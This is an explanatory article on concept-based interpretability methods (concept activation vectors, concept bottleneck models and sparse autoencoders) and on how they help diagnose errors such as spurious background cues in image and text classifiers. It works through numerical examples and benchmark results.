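# Concept-based methods for inspecting and correcting AI models: how people use them to diagnose errors

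## What it means to diagnose a model through concepts

Concept-based methods describe the inside of a neural network in terms of properties that people can name, such as "striped chest" or "water background". They belong to interpretability research, the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. People use these methods to explain a model's answers and, more practically, to correct its errors. A person who can see which properties the answers depend on may be able to work out why some of them are wrong, and then change the model. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) reviews both uses in computer vision. It is harder to tell whether the second use works, and which people it works for, than whether the explanations look sensible.

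### Latent space and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. In ResNet50, a common image classifier, the last layer before the output produces 2,048 activations, so at that point the network represents a photograph of a gull only as a list of 2,048 numbers. The space of all such lists is the network's latent space, where inputs that have something in common often lie close together. In early work on images, as Gupta and Narayanan recount, researchers found red cars near other red cars.

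Two thousand dimensions are impossible to picture, so *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a two-dimensional example with colours. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that every image becomes a point on a plane. Red images lie along the horizontal axis and blue images along the vertical one. A purple image lies at (1, 1), the sum of one step of red and one step of blue. "Red" is then a direction in the latent space, an arrow from the origin, and the further an image lies along it, the more red the network has detected.

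Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the results gives a score for how far the activations lie along that direction. If the direction for some property is (0.6, 0.8) and an image has the activations (2, 1), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations should make the network behave as if the property were more strongly present, and subtracting it should do the reverse. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the idea that properties correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. They treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other researchers have found properties that no single direction captures.

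Researchers use arrows rather than reading neurons one by one because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. In the real image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a person who reads the activation of one cannot tell which of its meanings applies.

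The leading explanation is crowding, or superposition: the network represents more properties than it has neurons. For example, the two-neuron layer described earlier can represent three properties (red, blue and striped) as three arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next. An image that is only red scores 1 along the red arrow, but it also scores −0.5 along the other two because the arrows are not at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this unwanted contribution interference. Setting negative scores to zero removes the error for this image, but an image that is both red and blue still scores 0.5 for each colour instead of 1. Crowding therefore causes little error as long as few properties occur together.

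Superposition is still a hypothesis about large networks, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a simple rotation has the same effect. If red and blue each start out aligned with their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both colours, even though the directions remain at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Under either account, the readable unit, where there is one, is more likely to be a direction than a neuron.

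### Concepts and spurious cues

For diagnosis, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise and that some method ties to a part of the latent space. "Webbed feet" is a concept if a direction or dedicated output is supposed to score higher when a picture shows webbed feet. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units people have no words for. A fault in one of those nameless units will not appear on any list of named concepts.

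Many of the faults that concept methods are meant to expose come from spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no proper connection to the task. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a well-known collection of sentence pairs, used to train models to decide whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. The contradictory pairs tend to contain words like "never", so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. It will then do well on average but badly on contradictions that contain no negation. Watermarks in photographs can also be spurious cues, and ordinary tests will not reveal the problem as long as the test data contain the same watermarks.

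Much of the research on concept methods uses two collections of bird pictures. The older is the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) of 2011. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with yes-or-no labels for 312 visual attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. They came from an online tool for identifying birds, and paid crowd workers labelled them for every image. CUB is attractive for concept research because each attribute can serve as a concept whose supposedly correct value is already recorded.

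Wah and colleagues themselves warned that CUB's attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than its species labels. Caltech also notes on the dataset's web page that some of the pictures appear in ImageNet, the huge image collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain networks. A network may therefore have seen some of the CUB test pictures before the test.

Sagawa and colleagues built the other collection, Waterbirds, from CUB. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious cue of known strength. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

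A standard ResNet50 trained on these pictures reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. The average is so high because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare. For this reason, studies with Waterbirds usually report the accuracy for the worst group, called worst-group accuracy.

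*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the labels here contain a known mistake, with three landbird species labeled "waterbird." When one of these birds appears against a forest, a model that correctly classifies it as a landbird is marked wrong, so small differences in worst-group accuracy on the uncorrected data deserve some suspicion.

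### Four tasks under one name

Diagnosing a model means finding out why it gives wrong answers, specifically enough that someone can act on the explanation. People use "diagnosing" and "debugging" for at least four different tasks, which the Waterbirds classifier can illustrate.

One task is to predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulating the model. A person who understands the classifier might expect it to output "landbird" for a picture of a gull in front of a bamboo forest. Another task is to notice that a particular answer is wrong. In this example, a person has to recognize that the bird is a gull and not a landbird, usually without a label to check against. Knowledge of birds may be enough for this, without any knowledge of the model.

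Finding a systematic fault requires comparing many errors. A single gull could be misclassified because of blur, an odd pose or an unusual species. If many misclassified images share a land background, they form what researchers call an error slice, which is a group of inputs with something in common on which the model repeatedly fails. This pattern doesn't establish the cause, because a network may encode the background without using it in its answer. Shi and colleagues stress that a well-described feature need not be one the network uses. To find out whether the network uses a feature, one has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

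The remaining task is repair: altering the model so that it no longer fails on the slice, preferably without new failures elsewhere.

Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all behaved identically, but they differed in the number of input features and in whether participants could see their inner workings. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. However, they were no better at following the model when doing so was to their advantage, and transparency made them worse at detecting and correcting its sizable mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload. These were not concept models, so the result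 does not apply to them directly, but it shows that a person who can predict a model's output will not necessarily catch its errors.

A model can also be repaired without looking inside the network. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a classifier to minimise its error on the worst group instead of its average error, with a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy stayed at 96.6%. The method required a group label for every training image, so somebody already had to know that backgrounds were the problem. Ordinary training may be able to repair a fault that is already known. Concept methods have the most to contribute when the fault is unknown, because finding it is then the bottleneck.

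### Three families of method and what a user can do with them

The methods differ in where the concepts come from and when they enter the model. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) are directions that a researcher fits in the latent space of a trained network, using examples with and without a chosen concept. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the answer from that list. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate networks that represent a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. People or language models name those features afterwards.

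With CAVs and standard CBMs, someone must think of a concept before the method can test for it. Barez and colleagues consider this a drawback for safety work, which is often concerned with failures nobody has foreseen, and suggest that methods that discover features may work better there. However, those methods produce a dictionary of features that somebody has to search and label.

What a user can do with the concepts matters as much as where they come from. The easiest thing is to read the concept scores and judge whether they make sense. The user may also correct a score, which researchers call an intervention. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that mistakes a living room for a bedroom because it has given the concept "bed" a score of 0.8. When the user sets that score to 0, the answer changes to "living room". This fixes only that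 one answer, and the model will make the same mistake on the next similar photograph.

To make a lasting repair, a user can delete a concept so that it no longer contributes to any answer, or retrain the model on new data or with a penalty for using the unwanted cue. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system, EluciDebug, that lets users see what the model relies on and change it in the same process. It sorts email and displays the words that push a message towards "work" or "personal", and the user can raise or lower the weight of any word. Teso and colleagues call the seeing "understanding" and the changing "control". The two are closely linked in a model that counts words, because the weight on the screen is the weight the model uses. In a deep network, the concept score on the screen is only an estimate of something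 in the latent space, so changing it may have more or less effect than the concept's name suggests.

### How researchers have tested the promise

Knab and colleagues surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs in May 2026 and found that systematic tests of interventions with real users are "still scarce". User studies of any kind are rare, and they often test whether people find the concept names meaningful, not whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or debug. Some papers present debugging as evidence that their method is useful, but the debugging is often simulated rather than done by a person.

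"Scarce" is a judgement from reading the literature, not a count. The survey's large table sorts the works by input, architecture and training method, and has no column for user studies. The survey also covers only CBMs, so we can't conclude from it that the same is true of CAVs or SAEs. Still, interaction with people is one of the main selling points of CBMs, so a lack of user studies matters more for them than it would for methods that aren't promoted this way.

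Corrections are easy to simulate on a dataset like CUB. The researcher replaces a wrong concept score with the value from the label file and recomputes the model's answer, repeating this thousands of times. This measures how much accuracy would improve if somebody supplied the right values. It does not show whether a birdwatcher or a doctor would know which of several hundred scores to check, supply the right value, or have the patience to continue.

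Other study designs have different limitations. A theorem can establish what a concept score could hide under stated assumptions, but not how often this happens in real models. When researchers plant a fault on purpose, they can check whether a method exposes it, but they also know where to look, which the owner of a faulty model does not. Experiments with people include the effects of human attention and error, but they usually involve small tasks and participants who have no stake in the result. When a team reports a fault from a model in practical use, the fault is real, but the team cannot count the faults it missed because no complete list exists. A strong result of one kind therefore cannot make up for a missing result of another. For example, simulated corrections do not show that a doctor would find the error, however many are run.

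## Concepts chosen in advance: concept vectors and concept bottlenecks

Suppose someone suspects that a trained bird classifier relies on water in the background. With a concept activation vector (CAV), they locate "water background" in the network's latent space and then test whether the network's answers depend on it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) removes the need to locate the concept, but someone has to build that model first.

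### Fitting a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs), which define a concept by examples. For "water background", the user gathers pictures of water and a set of random pictures, neither of which has to come from the network's training data. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. With two neurons, the boundary between the sets is a straight line. With 2,048, it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the water side. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search engine.

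*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) compares several ways to find this arrow. The simplest is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. For example, in a layer with two neurons, two water pictures might have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 1), which average (5, 1), and two random pictures might have (0, 4) and (2, 4), which average (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), an arrow of length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a CAV of (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1.

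This procedure returns a vector whether or not the network represents the concept, so the user should first check how accurate the linear classifier is on new pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy is usually 80–95%. In a skin-cancer model, however, accuracy for the features that dermatologists look for in moles was only 50–65% with random comparison pictures, and 60–75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Accuracy was 80–90% for rulers and dark corners, which are possible spurious cues in such photographs.

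The comparison set also affects what the vector means. If most of the random pictures show indoor scenes, a "water" vector may separate outdoor scenes from indoor ones instead. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing one concept directly with another, such as water with forest, when the distinction between them matters. Even then, a vector can also capture another concept that usually appears with the intended one.

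### From the vector to a TCAV score

An accurate linear classifier shows only that the network encodes the concept of water. To test whether the network uses that concept, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) relies on a second method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

The layers after the chosen one turn the activations into a raw score for each class, called a logit. Write *a* for a picture's activations, *h*(*a*) for the waterbird logit and *v* for the CAV. TCAV measures how fast the logit changes when the activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV:

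S = limit of [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε as ε goes to 0 = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the logit rises with each activation. Its score along the CAV is S, the picture's sensitivity to the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (pictures of the class with S > 0) / (all pictures of the class)

The table continues the two-neuron example with five invented waterbird pictures. The last column uses a slightly different CAV, like one that a new set of random pictures might produce.

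| Picture | Gradient | S with CAV (0.80, −0.60) | S with CAV (0.70, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 3 | (2.0, 0.0) | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 4 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.35) | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

A score near 1 means a small step towards water raises the waterbird logit for almost every picture, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect. The gradients differ from picture to picture because the later layers are not linear. If the chosen layer feeds straight into a linear output, every picture has the same gradient, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

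### Random vectors and unstable scores

Even a random set of photographs yields a CAV with a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time, then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept with no bearing on the class. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's average score with that of vectors fitted only to random pictures. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses fewer runs, reporting tests with 30 vectors per concept and a significance level of 0.05.

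A concept can pass this test without being important. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 from run to run. With 500 runs, the standard error is about 0.0045, so an average score of 0.52 passes easily. With 30 runs, the standard error is about 0.018, and the same average fails. The test can rule out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The TCAV score also measures that poorly, because it gives picture 5, with a sensitivity of 0.03, the same weight as picture 3, with a sensitivity of 1.60.

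Ignoring size also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking, because the sign for pictures like number 5 keeps switching. They warn that a user could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. They recommend averaging over several runs, each with a modest number of random pictures.

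Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the pictures to estimate one CAV well, and to change the formula. They pass each picture's sensitivity through a smooth curve instead of counting the picture as 0 or 1, so a value near zero counts as about one half. With the standard normal curve, the scores for the table's two columns are 0.67 and 0.63 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

The result of a test can also depend on the layer. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the "striped" vector distinguished striped pictures from others with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. Yet tests on the later layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while tests on earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. A user who tests only one layer may therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a concept.

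Despite these weaknesses, a TCAV score can point to a plausible cause of an error. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The model often rated grade 1 cases as grade 2. TCAV gave a fairly high score for grade 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor they consulted wanted to make the model rely less on these aneurysms for grade 1, but TCAV only measures and gave her no way to change the model.

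### Concept bottleneck models

A CBM is meant to provide such a setting. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the model into two parts. The concept encoder *g* turns an input *x* into concept scores, and the label predictor *f* computes the answer from those scores alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept.

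Training a concept bottleneck model requires data with a label for every concept. "Concept Bottleneck Models" used knee x-rays with 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and the bird photographs of CUB with 112 attributes. Because the CUB attribute labels are noisy, the paper replaced each one with the majority value for the species. For example, if most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This removes many mistakes, but it also gives some photographs labels for attributes that may not be visible in them.

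Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and the encoder learns separately to predict them. The two meet only when the model is in use, and the label predictor then has to work with imperfect scores that it never trained on. In sequential training, the encoder comes first and the label predictor learns from its output. The label predictor can then give less weight to a concept that the encoder detects badly. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

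error on the label + λ × (sum of the errors on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A very large λ approaches sequential training. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the model is an ordinary network.

The results on CUB show the disadvantages of the bottleneck. The ordinary network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept error by training linear classifiers on its activations, the same technique that produces CAVs.

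| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. A 3.1% concept error on CUB is low, but it still means that three or four of the 112 attributes are wrong for the average picture. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy because the encoder can adjust its concept scores to help predict the label. This also allows leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

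### Concept layers without concept labels

Few datasets have concept labels, because labelling *m* concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by *m*. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that CUB appeared in 72 of 123 papers on CBMs, while the next most common dataset appeared in 22.

One way around the shortage is to add a concept layer to a trained network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) fit a CAV for each concept, using 50 pairs of pictures that can come from another dataset. They use how far an input's activations lie along each CAV as its score for that concept. They then train a linear label predictor to produce the answer from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that a person can read it.

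With CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, a phrase can replace the example pictures. CLIP maps pictures and phrases into a shared latent space, so the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. This works only if the underlying network is CLIP's own image encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veils that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

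How much accuracy the post-hoc model loses depends on the concept list. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the original network reached 70.1% and the post-hoc model reached 52.0% with 170 general visual concepts. On a skin-lesion dataset, the post-hoc model with eight medical concepts nearly matched the original, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On a second skin dataset, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model matched the original there.

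Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid that adds a correction computed directly from the original activations. The hybrid brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 back up to 68.0%. But the correction bypasses the concepts, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole answer.

*Label-free* CBMs also don't need people to choose the concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to the class names. They then trained a layer on top of an existing network so that each neuron's activations across the training pictures followed CLIP's scores for one phrase, and discarded the phrases for which this failed. Finally, they trained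 a linear label predictor with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

The ImageNet model built by Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. On CUB the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%. CLIP's scores define the correct concept scores in such a model, so a mistake in CLIP can pass into the concept layer, with no human labels to check it against. The question about a class's usual surroundings may put "water" on the list for a seabird, which would make a spurious cue visible. For CUB, though, they asked only about important features.

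Some newer designs rely more on language. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models (2026)* describes a model that also computes the concept profile of each class from text, so a user can add a class by describing it. The paper criticises earlier designs because they can give accurate answers even when their concept scores do not match the concepts' names. A language model can also serve as the concept encoder. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that when a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a written rule turns the answers into a decision, the system is a CBM whose concepts are the questions.

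### One wrong answer, step by step

An invented CBM for the Waterbirds task shows how a user could trace an error. It has three concepts, and its label predictor computes

score = −1.0 + 2.0 × webbed feet + 2.5 × water background − 1.0 × perching feet

A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, the answer is "waterbird".

The model receives a picture of a landbird in front of a lake. The encoder scores webbed feet at 0.1, water background at 0.9 and perching feet at 0.6. The table shows what each term contributes, first with these scores and then with the true values.

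| Term | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | True value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.00 | | −1.0 |
| Webbed feet | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Water background | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Perching feet | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.60 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Score | | | 0.85 | | 0.5 |
| Output | | | 0.70 | | 0.62 |

The output of 0.70 is wrong, and the fault must lie in the label predictor. Setting every concept to its true value still gives a wrong output, 0.62, so the encoder's uncertainty about the perching feet does not explain the error. In the table, the water background adds 2.5 to the score, more than the feet can offset. Without the background term, the output would be correct with either the true values (a score of −2.0 and an output of 0.12) or the encoder's original scores (an output of 0.20).

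Removing the term can cause new errors. Suppose a gull is swimming on a lake with its feet under water, and the encoder gives 0.1 for webbed feet, 1 for water background and 0 for perching feet. The old rule gives 0.85, which correctly classifies the gull as a waterbird. The repaired rule gives 0.31, which misclassifies it as a landbird. The background was a spurious cue, but it had compensated for the encoder's failure to detect the hidden feet.

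### Three sources of error

The landbird in front of the lake is an example of a **bad rule**. The concept scores are correct, or the user has corrected them, but the label predictor still gives the wrong answer when a better rule over the same concepts would give the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues found such errors in their ImageNet model. For example, they corrected one prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper" by changing the weights on the concept "a green color".

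In a **misdetected concept**, the rule is adequate but the encoder gives a concept the wrong score. Suppose the repaired waterbird model, without its background term, is given an image of a landbird whose feet are hidden behind leaves. The encoder scores webbed feet at 0.9 and perching feet at 0.1, and the model outputs 0.67. With the true values, the output would be 0.12. The ImageNet model made this kind of error when it labelled a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet because of a high score for "a hat". Setting that score to zero corrected the answer.

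Small detection errors can add up when the rule is strict. Skirzyński and colleagues use a model that checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A valid board must pass all 27. If the encoder gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects about 24% of valid boards, even though its rule is perfect.

With a **missing concept**, no rule over the available concepts can classify every image correctly. For example, a grebe and a quail might both be photographed in front of a forest. The grebe is a waterbird, but its toes have lobes instead of webs. Neither bird has webbed or perching feet as the concept labels define them, so both have the true values (0, 0, 0). The waterbird model outputs 0.27 for both, and any other rule over these three concepts would also fail to distinguish them. The remedy is to add a concept, such as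 "lobed toes".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept set as complete when the input *X* adds almost no information about the label *Y* beyond what the concepts *C* provide (I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0). Real concept sets rarely meet this condition, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept beforehand. Some concepts are also hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of pairs of snake species that differ only in fine patterns.

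These definitions suggest an order for diagnosing an error. The user first checks the label itself, since some "errors" are correct answers to mislabelled pictures. The user then replaces all concept scores with their true values. If the answer becomes right, the error came from the encoder. If it stays wrong, the user looks for inputs that share the same true concept values but have a different label. Such inputs suggest that a concept is missing. If there are none, the label predictor is more likely to have learned a bad rule. This procedure works best with independent training, where the label predictor learned from true values. After sequential or joint training, true values may be unlike the scores the label predictor was trained on, and that mismatch could cause a wrong answer.

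The categories describe where an error arises, but its cause may lie elsewhere. For example, a model with no background concept can still rely on the background if its encoder uses water to predict webbed feet. In one test, Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training and then reshuffled the backgrounds. The encoder got about 7% of the concepts wrong, twice the rate on ordinary CUB pictures. A user would see a series of misdetected concepts rather than the reliance on backgrounds that caused them.

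### Sensitivity or a forced route

The user learns different things about the lake picture from the two families. With an ordinary classifier and a CAV, the user can learn that a small step towards "water" raises the waterbird logit for, say, 80% of waterbird pictures. This is evidence about the class as a whole, but it doesn't show what share of this picture's logit came from the lake, or what the network would have answered without the lake, because the derivative describes only tiny changes. The user can test larger changes by adding or subtracting a larger multiple of the CAV, but Koh and colleagues object that nobody knows how to change the activations for one concept alone.

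With the CBM, the user can see that the water background contributed 2.25 and can recompute the answer with any other value. Koh and colleagues stress that this is an experiment on the model. Changing the score for swelling in a knee, for example, shows how the model uses swelling but not whether swelling causes arthritis.

The CBM has this advantage because it is a different model. A user can study a network already in service with a CAV. If the user instead converts the network to a post-hoc CBM, any faults found are in the new model and may be absent from the original. On CIFAR-100, the 18-point gap in accuracy means that the two models give different answers for at least 18% of the images.

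The methods also differ in how much work it takes to add a concept. To test a new suspicion with a CAV, a user needs a few dozen example pictures and doesn't have to change the network. A standard CBM needs a label for the new concept on every training picture and must then be retrained. Post-hoc and label-free models reduce the labelling but still need a new label predictor.

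## Concepts extracted from the model and named afterwards

With CAVs and CBMs, someone has to suggest a concept before a user can test for it. Suppose most of the gull pictures in a bird classifier's training data carry the same photographer's watermark, and the classifier has learned to use it to identify gulls. "Watermark" is not on any list of bird attributes, and a language model is unlikely to suggest it as a feature of gulls. The alternative is to find recurring patterns in the network's activations and then work out what each one means.

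Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), an early method from 2019, cuts the pictures of one class into patches, runs each patch through the network, and clusters patches with similar activations. One cluster may contain water and another wings, and TCAV then gives each cluster a score for the class. Clustering assigns each patch to only one group, which suits a patch of plain water but not one that shows a wing against water. CRAFT, from 2023, instead factorises the activations, approximating those of each patch as a sum of a few shared directions with non-negative weights, so one patch can contain both concepts. With either method, a person looks at the patches and names each concept.

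### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also writes activations as sums of shared directions, but it has thousands of them and usually covers everything the model processes, not just one class. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer while using only a few of its own neurons, called features, at a time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) train one on a language model that sorts news articles by topic. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute separate activations for each. This model has 768 activations per token at the chosen layer. The SAE has 6,144 features, but only eight can be active for any one token.

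Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps of an SAE as

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here *h* is the list of activations. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score per feature. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, leaving the feature values *z*. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction in the latent space and adds the results to get *ĥ*, its reconstruction of *h*.

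The classic choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves the others alone. ReLU by itself would let the SAE use hundreds of features at once, so training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (sum of the feature values)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises every active feature. The penalty also shrinks the scores. If a single feature of size 2 is present, the SAE minimises (2 − *z*)² + α*z*, which gives *z* = 2 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the score is 1.9 instead of 2. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest scores, so it doesn't need the penalty and avoids this shrinkage.

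The two-neuron layer from the first section can illustrate what an SAE can and can't recover. Its arrows for red (1, 0), blue (−0.5, 0.87) and striped (−0.5, −0.87) have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. In this example, the SAE uses these arrows as both its encoder weights and its decoder directions, with ReLU and no added constants. The table shows what the SAE computes for two images.

| Step | Red at size 2 | Red and blue, each at size 1 |
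|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Scores for red, blue, striped | 2, −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| After ReLU | 2, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Reconstruction | (2, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |

The SAE recovers the red image exactly. For the two-colour image it finds the right features but at half their strength, because the red and blue arrows partly cancel. Doubling the encoder weights would correct this image, but the SAE would then give the purely red one a value of 4. A TopK rule with *k* = 1 would do worse on the two-colour image. Red and blue are tied, so the SAE would drop one of them, and a tiny change in the image would decide which. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so the interference is smaller but doesn't disappear.

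### From a feature to a name

After training, each feature in the dictionary has a number but no name. To name it, someone collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Doing this by hand is impractical for tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure for naming and scoring features. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the texts with the highest activations and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The feature's automatic interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing would give 0.5.

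Looking only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it seem more specific than it is. A feature may respond strongly to mathematics and weakly to anything with numbers in it. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore took examples from four bands of activation strength in *DECODE* (2026). They also object to using language models both to write and to grade the descriptions of features, because a mistake shared by the writer and the grader can go unnoticed.

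### Searching the dictionary for errors

A user who wants to know why a classifier fails can't read through 6,144 features, even when they have names. SAEfarer, a tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, sorts the features by how often they occur with a particular error. The news classifier chooses between World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For each feature, SAEfarer takes the articles in which at least one token activates it and counts them by true topic and predicted topic. If the user selects "predicted Business, actually Sci/Tech", a feature's score is the percentage of its articles with that error. A feature that is active in 200 articles, 30 of them with this error, scores 15%. The features with the highest scores move to the top of the list.

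Clicking a feature opens a page with snippets of text that activate it, the full table of predicted and true topics, and a plot of how the predicted probabilities change with the feature's strength. For example, one feature responds to sports statistics, and the classifier assigns a high probability to Sports wherever that feature is active. The user can also type a sentence to check whether it activates the feature.

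Some features will rank high by luck. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of articles, and 1,000 features unrelated to its errors are each active in five articles. About nine of these features would still show an error rate of 60% or more. SAEfarer displays how often each feature is active, so users can discount such cases. A high rank based on many articles is better evidence of an error slice, but not of what causes the errors. Articles about the profits of technology companies, for example, may simply be hard to classify.

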